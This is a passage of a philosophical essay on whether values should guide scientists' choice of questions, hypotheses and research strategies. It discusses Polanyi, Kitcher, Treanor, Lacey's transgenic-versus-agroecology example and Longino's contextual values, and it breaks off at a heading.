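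Values play a different part in DiMarco and Khalifa's earlier paper, *Inquiry Tickets*. There they say that it is rational to pursue a question if doing so serves one's goals, which may be moral or political, so values help determine the benefits of pursuing it. By their definition, pursuing a question also requires wanting to find a correct answer to it. They hold that a political goal can justify asking a question even if only evidence can justify the answer.

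Their example is a dispute about mountain bluebirds. In 1976, David Barash placed a model of a male bluebird near the nests of two pairs, at ten-day intervals. The males attacked the model and their mates before the eggs were laid, but stopped attacking their mates afterwards. Barash proposed that they were guarding against raising another male's young. The evolutionary biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin replied that the birds might have become used to the model. Gould also thought that research like Barash's served to defend existing social arrangements as part of human biology. One way to settle the matter was to ask how males behave if they first see the model after the eggs are laid. Another team investigated this in 1978 with more birds and found that the males did not attack the model at any stage, although the females repeatedly destroyed it.

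The case shows that people with opposite hopes can learn from the same question, but it is weaker evidence that political values led anyone to ask it. The 1978 team wrote that they had hoped to confirm that Barash's conclusions held widely, which sounds like an ordinary scientific motive. DiMarco and Khalifa concede that many other values, including epistemic ones, could have prompted the study.

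### Choosing a field, a question and a hypothesis

The parasitologist's project depends on three choices that philosophers often fail to distinguish. Someone chose malaria as the field and, within it, the question of why some children never become seriously ill. Someone must also choose which hypothesis to test first, the inherited trait or the antibodies. Different people may make these choices. The University of Turku's *What Should We Do in Science?* (2022) lists funding agencies, other decision-makers and individual scientists among those who judge which research is worth pursuing.

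Writers who concede that values may guide the choice of what to study do not always have the same choice in mind. Hempel speaks of topics, Betz of detailed research questions, and Elliott of hypotheses and theories. These choices depend on values to different degrees.

The concession is most convincing when a public body is choosing between fields. Money for malaria research could have gone to baldness research or hospital beds, and it would be strange to ignore what each would do for people. An individual scientist may choose malaria research for simpler reasons, such as a fascination with parasites or a good teacher.

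How much values shape the choice of a question depends heavily on the field. In medicine, the question itself often reflects a value judgment, as when researchers test whether a drug prevents deaths rather than whether it gets people back to work. *Project(ion) Management* describes a way to make such judgments openly, in which researchers use a planning stage to choose questions, goals and minimum standards that suit their wider social aims, then keep to them for the rest of the study. In particle physics, existing theory may play a much larger part in determining the question. Before physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012, they expected to learn a great deal from the search whether or not the particle existed. That made it an excellent question for anyone already committed to particle physics, but it didn't settle whether a government should pay for the collider. The government's decision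 is also hard to reverse because, as Fischer notes, a single collider addresses many questions and can shape research agendas for decades.

The concession is weakest for hypotheses. Once the parasitologist has her question, she could decide what to test first without considering anyone's welfare. She might start with the inherited trait because it explains why resistance runs in families, or because one cheap test could rule it out. Duerr and Fischer's account suits this choice well. But values could still influence the choice if, for example, she started with antibodies because they could lead to a vaccine, and the value-free ideal gives her no reason not to do so.

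She has to be more careful about her reasons here than when she chose the question. Early evidence for the antibody hypothesis would be a reason both to pursue it and to believe it, whereas the hope of a vaccine is a reason only to pursue it.

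## Whether questions can be ranked on purely epistemic grounds

The parasitologist could decide which hypothesis to test first without thinking about anyone's welfare. Suppose scientists and funders could choose questions and fields in the same way, by ranking questions according to how much the answers would add to knowledge. Moral and social values would then have no part in the choice, and the shared concession would be wrong.

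Percy Bridgman and Michael Polanyi, Elliott's two possible dissenters, may have held this view about "pure" research, which aims to understand the world rather than to make something useful. Bridgman, a physicist, argued after the Second World War that society should not hold scientists responsible for how other people use their discoveries. He thought that restricting what scientists could study would cripple the effort to understand nature. This argument supports letting scientists choose their questions freely, but they could still choose them for moral reasons. Polanyi comes closer to a purely epistemic ranking, because he describes the standards that scientists should use.

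### Polanyi's standards of merit

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, argues that scientists judge how important a problem is by the standards they use to judge finished work. He lists three:

- **Plausibility.** A contribution must be believable in light of current scientific knowledge.
- **Scientific value.** This combines accuracy, systematic importance and the intrinsic interest of the subject matter.
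- **Originality.** The more a discovery should surprise other scientists, the more original it is.

He thinks these standards apply to all of science, so scientists can compare discoveries in fields as different as astronomy and medicine. No one knows enough to do this alone, but each scientist can judge work in neighboring fields, and scientists in those fields can judge work in the fields next to theirs. He thinks funders should then move money from fields that produce little of merit to those that produce more.

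Polanyi also argues that choosing research for its benefits to society does not work. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio program what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, and a few months later the first atomic bomb exploded. If two well-informed people could not foresee this use forty years after Einstein published the theory, Einstein could hardly have taken it into account when he began.

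The story is good evidence that people cannot predict the uses of fundamental physics. It is weaker evidence about medicine, where a funder can be fairly sure that a working malaria drug would save lives. Polanyi sets aside research in industrial and government laboratories, so he may not have meant his argument to cover drug trials. The story also does not show that scientific merit is free of values. Polanyi himself says that scientific opinion about what is interesting rests on "delicate value-judgments". He evidently did not mean judgments about public welfare, but to be purely epistemic, the standards of scientific merit must also rank questions without relying on any other human concern.

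### What each standard can rank

Plausibility applies mainly to answers. In 1947, the physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms releasing astonishing amounts of energy when they struck a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could not identify a mistake, but they did not believe the result or think it worth repeating. Polanyi thinks they missed nothing by ignoring it. Plausibility can also eliminate a question that assumes something almost certainly false, such as how telepathy passes through walls. But it cannot eliminate either of the funder's two trials, because malaria and baldness both exist.

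Accuracy and consistency with the evidence are also properties of answers, not questions. Polanyi could reply that some questions are more likely than others to receive an accurate answer, and this seems to be why he counts accuracy in favor of physics. But if accuracy were the only standard, a scientist should study the distance between two grains of sand rather than a child's immunity to malaria, because with the right instruments she could measure the distance far more accurately.

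Originality doesn't help much either in ranking questions. Polanyi says that the discovery of Neptune was daring and ingenious but had no great systematic importance, so scientists can be surprised by something that makes little difference to the rest of science. Surprise also depends on expectations, which people mostly form about things that already interest them. For example, the exact number of pebbles on a beach wouldn't surprise anyone, because people have no expectations about it.

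Systematic importance is more promising. Polanyi does not define it, but he associates it with theories of wide scope, and an answer can naturally be said to have it if it helps to answer many other questions. Learning how the malaria parasite enters red blood cells would help the parasitologist explain why some people resist the disease and how an infection spreads through the body. She would learn much less from finding out which of two dyes makes the parasite easier to photograph. She can therefore rank the first question above the second without considering whether anyone ought to cure malaria.

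This works because both questions belong to the same field, so she can compare what they contribute to it. Suppose instead she has to compare the question about red blood cells with the question of how hair follicles regrow, which might be just as important to biologists who study skin. She could count the further questions that each answer would help with, but the total would depend on how she divided them up. For example, "Why do some people resist malaria?" is one question, or dozens if she asks it separately about each age group and region.

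Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, points out that it makes little sense to choose between quantum mechanics and Darwin's theory of natural selection, because they do not compete to explain the same things. A funder may still have to choose which of them to support, and she cannot work out which subject is more important from how well each theory explains its own.

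Polanyi would answer that scientists in neighboring fields can together compare astronomy with medicine. An astronomer can compare astronomy with physics, a physicist can compare physics with chemistry, and so on up to medicine. But a different route between the same two fields, perhaps through statistics, might give a different result, and Polanyi does not explain why the results should match. Even if they did, this would show that scientists agree about what is important, and they could agree because they share tastes.

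Intrinsic interest depends on taste most obviously. Polanyi says that living things are much more interesting than the inanimate things physicists study, and that physics compensates with its accuracy and theoretical scope. Many physicists would disagree, and it is hard to see what evidence could show either side to be wrong. *A New Direction for Science and Values* (Hicks 2014) describes how this mattered in archaeology. According to the historian Londa Schiebinger, male archaeologists treated only a small range of ancient stone tools as interesting, chiefly weapons, which they assumed men had made. Women in the field typically studied the simpler flake tools found on the floors of houses. The weapons interested people with particular ideas about the past, but nothing about the stones themselves made them more worthy of study than the household tools.

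Polanyi could reply that some scientific interests are much more widely shared. He mentions the excitement in the newspapers over new work in astronomy, and says the public found it interesting for essentially the same reasons as the scientists did. That makes the interest less arbitrary, but even a question that fascinates nearly everyone is ranked where it is because of people's interest in it.

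### The problem of trivial truths

Someone who wanted a purely epistemic ranking could drop intrinsic interest and say that scientists should look for as much truth as possible. The usual objection is that trivial truths are easy to collect. A man who spent the summer counting the blades of grass in each square inch of his lawn could learn as many truths as a genetics laboratory, for much less money, but hardly anyone would say he had done equally good research.

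*Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (Treanor 2012) collects several versions of this argument. William Alston notes that if we wanted only to acquire as many truths as possible, we could do no better than memorize telephone directories. Michael DePaul asks readers to compare all the beliefs that make up a well-established scientific theory and the evidence for it with an equal number of true beliefs about simple sums and their own passing thoughts. He expects most people to say that the first set is better *as knowledge*. Since both sets contain the same number of truths, he concludes that truth cannot be the only thing with epistemic value.

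A few philosophers seem willing to say that the two sets are equally good. Hu (2016), in *Why Do True Beliefs Differ in Epistemic Value?*, reads Jonathan Kvanvig and Michael Lynch as holding that all true beliefs have equal purely epistemic value, even the belief that a beach has an even number of grains of sand. This view removes the objection, but it also means that scientists have no epistemic reason to prefer genetics to counting grass.

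Treanor replies that the argument counts truths in the wrong way. Knowing that a man has a daughter and a son is better than knowing only that he has a daughter because it is knowing *more* truth. Similarly, a fact about sand and the fact that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity each take one sentence to state, but the sentence about stars may contain far more truth. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by counting swigs. If he is right, a scientist could choose to study genetics rather than lawns simply because she wants more truth.

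Hu objects that DePaul was comparing beliefs, not sentences, and that someone can believe a statement without believing everything it implies. He also offers a harder example, in which one person knows how many commas there are on every page of every book published since 1990, and another knows only that oxygen is necessary for combustion. The first person seems to know many more truths, however much the fact about oxygen contains, but Hu thinks the second has the more valuable knowledge.

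This example is a problem for anyone who measures knowledge by the number of truths, but Treanor argues in *Truth and Epistemic Value* that no such count can work. Counting sentences fails because an encyclopedia contains more truth than a tourist pamphlet about one Scottish castle, even if the whole encyclopedia is printed as a single enormous sentence. Counting the simplest truths in each sentence fails because there is no good reason to think that ordinary sentences break down into such truths. Counting the truths that each text leaves out also fails, because although the pamphlet leaves out more, both leave out infinitely many, and probably the same infinite number.

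Treanor, in *The Proper Work of the Intellect*, proposes instead to measure how closely a person's picture of the world resembles the world. He imagines a competition in which robots form beliefs about a cubic mile around the summit of Chimborazo, a mountain in Ecuador. One robot describes something like a deflating football. Another describes a mountain of roughly the right shape but covered in mayonnaise. A third gets everything right except the height, which is off by a millimeter. The third robot plainly does best, although each has infinitely many true beliefs and infinitely many false ones.

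The example is persuasive because the robots are all describing the same thing. But a funder has to compare an accurate picture of malaria with an accurate picture of baldness, and it isn't clear which would make her overall picture more like the world. Treanor admits that philosophers have no good theory of what this kind of similarity is. His argument gives reason to doubt that trivial truths refute the view that inquiry aims at truth, but it does not provide a ranking that anyone could use to choose a question.

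Hu also discusses Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Stephen Grimm's attempt to keep truth as the only basic epistemic value while allowing some truths to have more of that value than others. They say that a truth is significant to the extent that it answers "questions that we want answered". Hu thinks this is inconsistent, since truth alone cannot explain why two equally true beliefs differ in value. This dispute hardly matters for the choice of research questions, because even if Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm are right, we have to know which questions people want answered before we can say which answers are most valuable.

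### Kitcher's account of significance

Philip Kitcher bases the ranking entirely on human interests. In 1993, in a passage that Treanor quotes, he wrote that most of the truths we could easily acquire are boring and that "What we want is significant truth." In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he argued that no truth is significant apart from what people care about.

Kitcher compares the sciences to maps. A road map and a geological map of the same region can both be accurate, but they show different things because drivers and geologists want to know different things. No map is best for every purpose. He thinks that people's interests similarly determine which scientific answers are worth having, although the world determines whether an answer is correct.

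This seems wrong for highly technical research, since few people have a natural interest in the shape of a protein. Kitcher explains such cases with significance graphs, diagrams in which arrows connect questions, findings and techniques to the things that make them important. A graph for the parasitologist's work might begin with the shape of a protein on the surface of the malaria parasite. Knowing its shape would help her explain how the parasite enters red blood cells. That would help explain why some children never become seriously ill, which might lead to a vaccine. Another arrow might run from the blood cells to the history of human evolution, since malaria has affected which inherited traits survived.

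Kitcher thinks all scientific significance comes from practical concerns and natural curiosity, usually mixed together. The vaccine matters because people want to save children's lives, while human evolution matters to many people simply because they are curious about where they came from. The graph also changes over time. If another team developed a perfect vaccine, the protein would lose much of its practical importance, although nothing about the protein would have changed.

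Kitcher's account may make significance too easy to obtain. Some chain of arrows connects almost any question, even how many blades of grass are on a lawn, to something that somebody is curious about. Kitcher can say that some connections are much weaker than others, but a graph of arrows does not provide a way to measure their strength or to weigh one person's curiosity against another's illness.

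Molinari (2026), in a conference talk, challenges Kitcher's claim that science is inherently significant. He argues that some science is worthless, and he proposes three jointly sufficient conditions for this: only a small community works on it, its goals hardly overlap with those of other scientists, and it has few achievable benefits outside its own field. He suggests that some classification systems and speculative models meet these conditions. The conditions seem too harsh on new fields, which often begin with a handful of people whose goals nobody else shares. Even if Molinari is right that some science is worthless, his test does not rank questions independently of human interests, because it depends on what other people are trying to achieve.

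### Is fundamental knowledge better knowledge?

The more serious objection to Kitcher is that he may have the explanation backwards. Perhaps people are curious about the origin of the universe because it is important. On this view, some facts are fundamental, and someone who understands them knows the world better than someone who has only learned many details.

Theodore Sider has defended an idea of this kind, which Sass criticizes in *Veritism, Naturalness, and Epistemic Significance*. Sider thinks the world has an objective structure, and that true beliefs are better if they also capture it. For example, it is true both that an emerald is green and that it is "green or a penguin". The first belief seems better because green things really do resemble each other, whereas "green or a penguin" groups unrelated things. Sider holds that this advantage is a basic epistemic value, which does not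 depend on truth or on anything else. Sass replies that the first belief is better because it is more significant, and that significance gets its value from truth.

Even if Sider is right, his idea helps scientists word their questions more than it helps them choose which ones to ask. It gives a parasitologist a reason not to study a category made up of malaria patients and penguins. But distance is a legitimate physical quantity, so Sider's standard does not obviously count against measuring the distance between two grains of sand. If instead the most fundamental facts are always the best to know, particle physics will outrank nearly all of biology. A defender of pure research might accept this as a ranking of knowledge, while allowing that hospitals have other priorities. He would still have to explain why someone who understands malaria thoroughly and knows little about quarks has worse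 knowledge than someone who knows the reverse, and not just different knowledge.

The best argument for general theories is that they help answer many other questions. Newton's law of gravitation applies to tides, planets and falling apples, so people with different interests have reason to want it. Kitcher had argued in earlier work that scientists explain by unifying, showing that a few patterns of reasoning account for many different facts. By 2001, he doubted that the search for unity or for laws could give all of science a single aim. Many sciences have not turned out to follow from a small set of basic laws, and what counts as a good explanation often depends on what the person asking wants to know.

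### How much of the ranking could be epistemic

These arguments allow a partial ranking on epistemic grounds. Scientists can reject questions that assume something false, that someone has already answered, or that no available method could answer. They can also rank one question above another when answering the first would help them answer the second. If the parasitologist cannot understand immunity until she knows how the parasite enters red blood cells, anyone who wants to understand immunity has reason to study that first.

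Rankings of this kind depend on having something further that one wants to know. Someone who wants to understand malaria can use them to decide which question to answer first, but not to decide whether to study malaria or baldness. None of the epistemic standards settles that choice. Accuracy and plausibility do not favor either topic, there is no common scale for comparing their systematic importance, and nobody knows how to measure which answer contains more truth.

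Something outside these standards must therefore settle the choice between fields, but it need not be a moral or social value. A wealthy donor fascinated by parasites could fund malaria research for that reason alone. The shared concession is too strong if it means that *every* choice of a question rests on moral, social, political, religious or commercial values.

Non-epistemic values are harder to avoid when the money belongs to other people. Polanyi thought that universities should ask voters to support science for the sake of exploring nature, and he saw no reason why they would refuse. But voters are curious about different things, and some of them are ill. A public funder that pays for research because astronomers are curious about it has made a judgment about fairness, namely that their curiosity deserves the money more than other people's curiosity or medical needs.

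## Lacey on research strategies

After someone has chosen a question, researchers still have to decide what kind of answer to look for. The philosopher Hugh Lacey calls this adopting a strategy. He argues that social values often determine which strategy scientists adopt, and that the strategy determines which theories they consider and which data they collect. He also holds that social values should not influence whether scientists accept a theory. Some philosophers therefore list him among the defenders of value-free science, and others among its critics.

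### Five moments and three ideals

Lacey divides scientific work into what he calls moments, and their number has grown over the years. Chau (2015), in *Far from Value-Free*, a dissertation that defends Lacey's approach, counts two moments in his work of 1999, three in 2005 and five later. Lacey, in *Existe uma distinção relevante entre valores cognitivos e sociais?*, uses the three-moment version, in which scientists adopt a strategy, accept theories and apply what they have learned. The list of five comes from an interview published by Meckien (2014), in *Hugh Lacey’s Model to Analyze the Relationship between Values and Scientific Endeavor*:

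1. Adopting a research strategy.
2. Carrying out the research.
3. Evaluating theories and hypotheses.
4. Disseminating the results.
5. Applying the knowledge.

The moments are logically distinct but need not happen in this order. A team already testing theories may find that it has been collecting the wrong data and go back to change its strategy. Lacey allows social values a proper role at every moment except the third.

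He also distinguishes three ideals that people often conflate when they call science value-free. Impartiality concerns the third moment. According to Lacey and Mariconda's *O modelo da interação entre as atividades científicas e os valores*, it means that scientists are right to accept a theory about a domain of phenomena if and only if, given sufficient relevant data about that domain, the theory satisfies the cognitive values to a high degree and better than its rivals do. Lacey's cognitive values include fit with the data, explanatory power and consistency. Unlike Laudan, he does not distinguish them from epistemic values.

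Neutrality is an ideal for scientific knowledge as a whole. Lacey says that every value outlook that is viable in a democratic society should be able to use some of this knowledge, and that the whole body of it should serve those outlooks more or less equally. If scientists learned a great deal that helped seed companies and almost nothing that helped small farmers, science would not be neutral, even if every result were correct. However, deciding which outlooks count as viable would itself require a value judgment.

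Autonomy means that religious, political and economic interests do not interfere with scientists' agendas and methods. Lacey admits that this ideal is hard to state precisely, because scientists depend on outside funding. He wants to allow outside influence but not interference. A government that pays for malaria research and refuses to pay for baldness research has influenced the agenda, and a baldness researcher might call that interference.

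Chau points out that defenders of the value-free ideal hope to make science neutral by keeping values out of it. Lacey thinks that neutrality requires a greater variety of values in science, because people with different values look for different kinds of knowledge.

### What a strategy is

Lacey (2012), in *Reflections on science and technoscience*, defines a strategy by its two main functions. A strategy restricts the kinds of theories researchers may consider, including the concepts and models they may use and the possibilities they may explore. It also selects the kinds of data they gather and the terms in which they report them.

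Lacey holds that scientists cannot do research without a strategy. Suppose an agronomist in a maize field wants to decide what matters from the evidence alone. She could sequence the plants' DNA, weigh the cobs, count the beetles or ask the farmer how much he owes for seed. Like Weber's historian at the wheat market, she could go on observing forever. None of these observations is evidence until she has a hypothesis that it could support or undermine. She also cannot test a hypothesis about debt if she has recorded only DNA. Cognitive values can't help her at this stage, because they are standards for comparing theories in light of data, and she doesn't have either yet. She therefore needs at least a rough idea of which theories and data to look for before she can assess any evidence, though she may revise that idea later.

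A strategy is also different from a question. Two researchers may both ask why the rice harvest in a region keeps failing, and one may look for genes that make the plants vulnerable to disease while the other looks at how farmers plant and sell their crops. Someone can accept that values may influence the choice of topic without accepting that they may influence the choice of strategy. Lacey accepts both, so he allows values to help decide which data scientists collect, and some defenders of the ideal would forbid this.

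### Decontextualizing strategies and the control of nature

Lacey argues that modern scientists overwhelmingly prefer what he calls decontextualizing strategies. Researchers who use them explain things by their underlying structure, the interactions of their parts and the laws that govern them. They leave out how those things relate to human purposes, social arrangements and, often, their ecological surroundings. They mostly collect measurements, many of them from experiments. A molecular biologist who studies a seed this way describes its genome and what happens when she alters it. Her theory does not cover a company's patent on the seed, so she has no reason to collect data about the patent.

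In *A View of Scientific Methodology as a Source of Ignorance in Controversies*, Lacey (2020) calls this research extraordinarily fruitful and expects it to remain so. He objects only to treating it as all or nearly all of science. Some questions also need what he calls context-sensitive strategies, in which researchers study things together with their social, economic and historical circumstances.

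Lacey explains this preference by arguing that decontextualizing strategies and the "values of technological progress" support each other. He traces these values to Francis Bacon, the early modern philosopher who wanted science to give people power over nature. People who hold them prize the control of natural objects, especially through new technology, and like to define problems in ways that allow a technological solution. Decontextualizing strategies suit them because, for example, knowing a seed's molecular structure makes it easier to alter the seed. When the research succeeds, the new technology in turn makes control seem more attainable and more worth having.

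Lacey accepts that many scientists simply want to understand the world, not to dominate nature. He mentions quantum entanglement, a connection between separated particles. Theorists studied it for decades with no application in sight, and governments and companies now hope to use it in a new kind of computer. The example shows that such knowledge can give people control even when nobody sought it for that purpose. It is weaker evidence that a desire for control explains the research, since the theorists may have had no such desire.

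Lacey also denies that explaining the preference justifies it. To justify it by the values of technological progress, one would have to show, among other things, that most practical problems have only technological solutions. Decontextualized research alone could not show this, because one would also have to study non-technological solutions where people use them.

Alternative strategies have their own links to values. *The methodological strategies of agroecological research* (2021) describes how the strategies of agroecology, an alternative approach to farming, similarly support, and are supported by, values such as social justice and environmental sustainability.

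### Transgenic crops and agroecology

Lacey's main example is the dispute between supporters of transgenic crops and supporters of agroecology. Transgenic crops are genetically engineered, for example to survive a herbicide. Agroecology is both a way of farming and a science that studies farms as ecosystems, including the people who work on them. Lacey writes in *Food and agricultural systems for the future* (2015) that agroecologists try to balance productivity with sustainability, the health of farming communities, the strength of local culture, and local people's ability to make their own decisions.

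The two kinds of researcher could work in the same field and do quite different things there:

| | Transgenic research | Agroecology |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which traits can genetic engineers give a crop, and which could a company sell? | Which combinations of farming methods could feed people sustainably? |
| Theories considered | How genes and molecules produce a plant's traits | How soil, crops, insects, farmers and markets affect one another |
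| Data collected | Genetic and chemical measurements, and results from laboratories and small field trials | Yields, biodiversity, community health, local history and farmers' own observations |
| A possible result | An inserted gene lets the plant survive a herbicide | Planting two varieties together slows the spread of a disease |

The second result comes from a real study by Zhu and colleagues. In the 1990s, a fungus destroyed much of the rice crop across a large region of China, where farmers planted each field with a single variety. The researchers tried planting two varieties in alternate rows. As Lacey describes it, one variety gave higher yields but was vulnerable to the fungus, while the other resisted the fungus and formed a barrier to its spread on the wind. Within two years the fungus had almost disappeared, total yields were much larger and farmers were using far less fungicide.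 Genetic engineers had raised the prospect of a transgenic solution but had not started the research.

Scientists could accept both results impartially. A seed company executive would have to admit that the alternate rows worked, and a campaigner against the company that the inserted gene works. Both results would pass Weber's test of the Chinese reader.

The rice study is less useful for showing that agriculture needs context-sensitive strategies, because disease, yield and fungicide use are ordinary measurable quantities, and a plant scientist with no interest in village life could have run the trial. Lacey's argument is stronger for questions about whether farmers could keep using a method for decades, or how it would affect their communities. Researchers need farmers' help to answer these questions, since farmers usually know far more about how their land varies and what has happened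 on it. Researchers can also combine the two kinds of strategy. Lacey reports that farmers and scientists have developed drought-resistant maize by traditional selection, with help from genomic analysis.

### The claim that there is no alternative

Supporters of transgenic crops often claim that no other kind of farming could feed the world's growing population. Lacey treats this as a factual claim that needs evidence. To test it, researchers would have to develop the alternatives in many places over a long period and find out where they fail. Even good research into which traits engineers can add to a crop does not test the claim.

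If institutions fund a great deal of transgenic research and very little agroecology, most of the well-supported results will be about transgenic crops. It will then be true that there is little evidence that agroecology could feed the world, and people can easily make the mistake Lacey describes, which is to conclude that it could not. Similarly, a funder who paid only for trials of malaria drugs could not cite those trials as evidence that mosquito nets don't work.

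Lacey applies the same standard to his own side. He thinks agroecology's local successes show that it could spread further, but he does not claim they show it could feed everyone. Research might find that it needs too much labor to supply large cities, in which case the world would still need some industrial farming, perhaps with transgenic crops.

Lacey may exaggerate how much of the relevant evidence requires a context-sensitive strategy. Ordinary field trials can compare the yields of two farming methods. If agroecology consistently produced far less food from the same land, this would be some evidence that it could not replace industrial farming, even if nobody had studied farmers' values or communities.

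Lacey makes a similar argument about safety. Standard risk assessments use laboratory and small field studies to test for physical, chemical and biological harm, so they cannot show whether seed patents will drive small farmers off their land. Lacey works with opponents of transgenic crops in Brazil and denies that scientists have reached a consensus that the crops are safe. Kitcher, by contrast, criticizes opponents who dismiss reports of minimal environmental risk as the product of "monied interests". A reader can accept Lacey's point about method without sharing his doubts about safety. Laboratory studies don't measure rural poverty, but that is no reason to think that the crops are dangerous to eat.

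### Adopting, holding and endorsing

In *‘Holding’ And ‘Endorsing’ Claims In The Course Of Scientific Activities*, Lacey (2015) distinguishes three attitudes scientists may take toward a claim at different moments of their work: adopting, holding and endorsing it. In his 2012 paper, he describes three ways of accepting a claim or theory, which seem to match these attitudes.

Scientists may accept a theory as the best framework for further research, which looks like what Lacey later calls adopting. Accepting a theory in this way is close to Laudan's idea of pursuit, because a plant scientist can use a theory of drought resistance to decide which genes to study while expecting a better theory to replace it.

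Holding a claim seems to correspond to counting it as established knowledge. Scientists can hold a claim when they have tested it repeatedly, answered its critics, and cannot think of another study that might make a difference. Lacey's example is Newton's theory, which later physicists replaced as a general theory but which remains reliable for projectiles and most of the planets. Impartiality applies to holding, so scientists should hold a claim only because of the data and the cognitive values.

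To endorse a claim is to judge that the evidence for it is strong enough to act on, given how bad the consequences would be if it were false. Rudner's argument from inductive risk centers on this judgment. A regulator may have to decide whether farmers can plant a new crop long before anyone can observe its effects over thirty years. She can endorse the claim that the crop is safe without holding it. Lacey thinks that scientists can rarely do more than endorse claims about the risks of new technology, and that presenting such claims as established knowledge violates impartiality.

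These distinctions help explain the disagreement about how to classify Lacey. Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht cite his 1999 book to explain what the value-free ideal allows. According to Chau, Douglas treats Lacey's position as a modern version of the ideal. Chau thinks this is a mistake, because Lacey gives social values an essential role in choosing strategies and lets them influence endorsement. Lacey upholds the ideal's rule that social values should play no part in accepting a claim if accepting means holding it, but not if it means endorsing it. His position also depends on a workable distinction between cognitive and social values, which Longino disputes.

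### Whether fruitfulness could choose the strategy

A defender of the traditional view might say that scientists do not need social values to choose a strategy. Lacey (1999) describes a view of this kind, on which fundamental research gets its direction from the search for theories that satisfy the cognitive values to a high degree and explain large classes of phenomena. Scientists could then adopt whichever strategy produces the most such theories, and decontextualizing strategies have an excellent record of producing them.

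Lacey agrees that a strategy must be justified by producing well-supported results. But he argues that the record of decontextualizing strategies explains only why scientists use them so much, not why they neglect the others. A strategy's record also depends partly on funding, because a strategy that few people have tried has had little chance to produce anything. Even with equal funding, it would be hard to say whether a theory of plant genomes is more successful than a theory of why villages go hungry, for the same reason that it is hard to rank malaria research against baldness research on epistemic grounds.

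The objection does show that scientists can sometimes choose a strategy without considering social values. If two strategies address the same question, scientists can try both and keep the one whose theories do better. Someone who only wants to know how cells work can choose molecular biology for that reason. Lacey's claim allows for these cases. In an interview with the philosophy journal ethic@, he said that social values are "often the key factor" in choosing a strategy, not that they always are.

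### Impartiality when only one strategy has funding

Impartiality requires a theory to do better than its rivals. If one research strategy gets all the funding, scientists may not have developed any rival theories, and a theory can meet this requirement because it has no competition. A critic could conclude that impartiality is then an empty requirement.

This is too strong for claims about a narrow domain. Funding agroecology would not change whether plants with the inserted gene survive the herbicide. A theory without rivals must still satisfy the cognitive values to a high degree, and many theories do not.

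The objection is more serious for broader claims. If only geneticists had received money to explain the rice losses in China, they might have found a gene that made the plants vulnerable to the fungus. Their account would have fit their data and had no competitor, so they might have accepted it as the full explanation. But planting whole fields with one variety also helped the disease to spread, and they would have collected no data about that. Lacey could reply that they had accepted their theory for too large a domain, since they had enough data to explain why individual plants were vulnerable but not why the region lost so much rice. He would be right, but the people most likely to notice the mistake would be those who received no money.

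Lacey's test for established knowledge has the same weakness. It depends on whether anyone can suggest a further study that might make a difference, which in turn depends on who works in the field and what they can examine. Lacey reports that agribusiness companies normally denied independent researchers access to the transgenic seeds they needed, and that the contracts for using the seeds did not permit scientific studies. A claim could then go unchallenged because nobody was able to test it.

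Lacey wants institutions to support many strategies so that science can serve people with different values. The rice example gives him a second reason, because scientists using one strategy may find causes that those using another had no reason to look for. A funder would still have to decide how much to spend on each strategy, and that decision can't be made on the basis of impartiality.

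## Longino on constitutive and contextual values

Lacey's account works only if scientists who have let social values influence their choice of strategy can still keep those values out of their judgment of a theory. The American philosopher Helen Longino argues that no rule of evidence can guarantee this. Scientists need background assumptions before they can treat anything as evidence, and she thinks those assumptions can carry social values.

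### Two kinds of value and five ways in

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Longino sorts values by their source. Constitutive values come from the aims of science and give scientists their rules of good method. Her examples include accuracy, simplicity and explanatory power. Contextual values are the personal, social and cultural values of the world in which scientists work. In a malaria trial, for example, wanting accurate measurements reflects a constitutive value, while wanting to save children reflects a contextual one.

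Longino's distinction resembles the one between epistemic and non-epistemic values, but her definitions do not mention truth. Explanatory power can be a constitutive value because scientists aim to explain things, even if it is not evidence that a theory is true.

She lists five ways in which contextual values can influence research:

1. They can affect scientific practices, as when a drug company keeps unwelcome trial results secret.
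2. They can determine which questions scientists ask about something and which they ignore.
3. They can affect the data, both which data scientists select and how they describe them.
4. They can lie behind the specific assumptions that scientists use to draw conclusions in one area of research.
5. They can lie behind global assumptions, which shape research across a whole field.

Values can enter science through the description of data, though this is easy to overlook. Evolutionary psychologists have studied "rape" in flies and ducks. According to Gannett (2008) in *Value-Free Science?*, the philosopher John Dupré argues that such studies cannot separate the word from its meaning in human society.

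Defenders of the value-free ideal accept that values may influence the choice of research questions, because they think a fair test ignores where a question came from. Longino agrees that values may influence this choice, but she doubts that the test is as well protected from them as the defenders think. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science* (2004), she explains that if sound method keeps values out, critics of a sexist theory can object to it only by finding a mistake in the method. If a study concluded that women are biologically worse at math, and its methods passed every check, the critics would have to accept the result, however unfortunate they found it. Longino therefore wanted to know whether a study could pass every check and still depend on someone's view of women.

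### What turns data into evidence

Longino uses an example like the following to show that data alone do not determine what they are evidence for. Suppose researchers find that boys with more of a certain hormone get into more fights, and conclude that the hormone causes the fighting. Fighting might instead raise the hormone level, so the finding supports their conclusion only if they assume that hormones regulate behavior and are not merely affected by it.

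She thinks the same is true throughout science, because hypotheses say more than the data do. Researchers infer causes from correlations, and physicists infer particles that nobody can see from signals in a detector. Logic alone cannot justify these inferences, so scientists also need an assumption that connects the data to the hypothesis. They may have evidence for that assumption, but this evidence depends on further assumptions. Eventually, according to Longino's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), they reach assumptions for which no evidence is available. Scientists might hold one of these because it suits their politics or their idea of how families should live. A rule for weighing data will not expose this, since they apply the rule with the assumption already in place.

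Longino argues that contextual values *can* enter in this way and that nobody can guarantee their absence, but not that they are always present. Her argument requires only that the evidence scientists have now does not decide between the theories. *Feminism, Underdetermination, and Values* notes that many philosophers doubt whether the history of science contains any pairs of theories that no possible evidence could tell apart, and that this kind of argument does not need such pairs. Longino still regards observations and experiments as the most secure grounds for judging a theory, which is why she calls her view contextual empiricism.

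### Man the hunter and woman the gatherer

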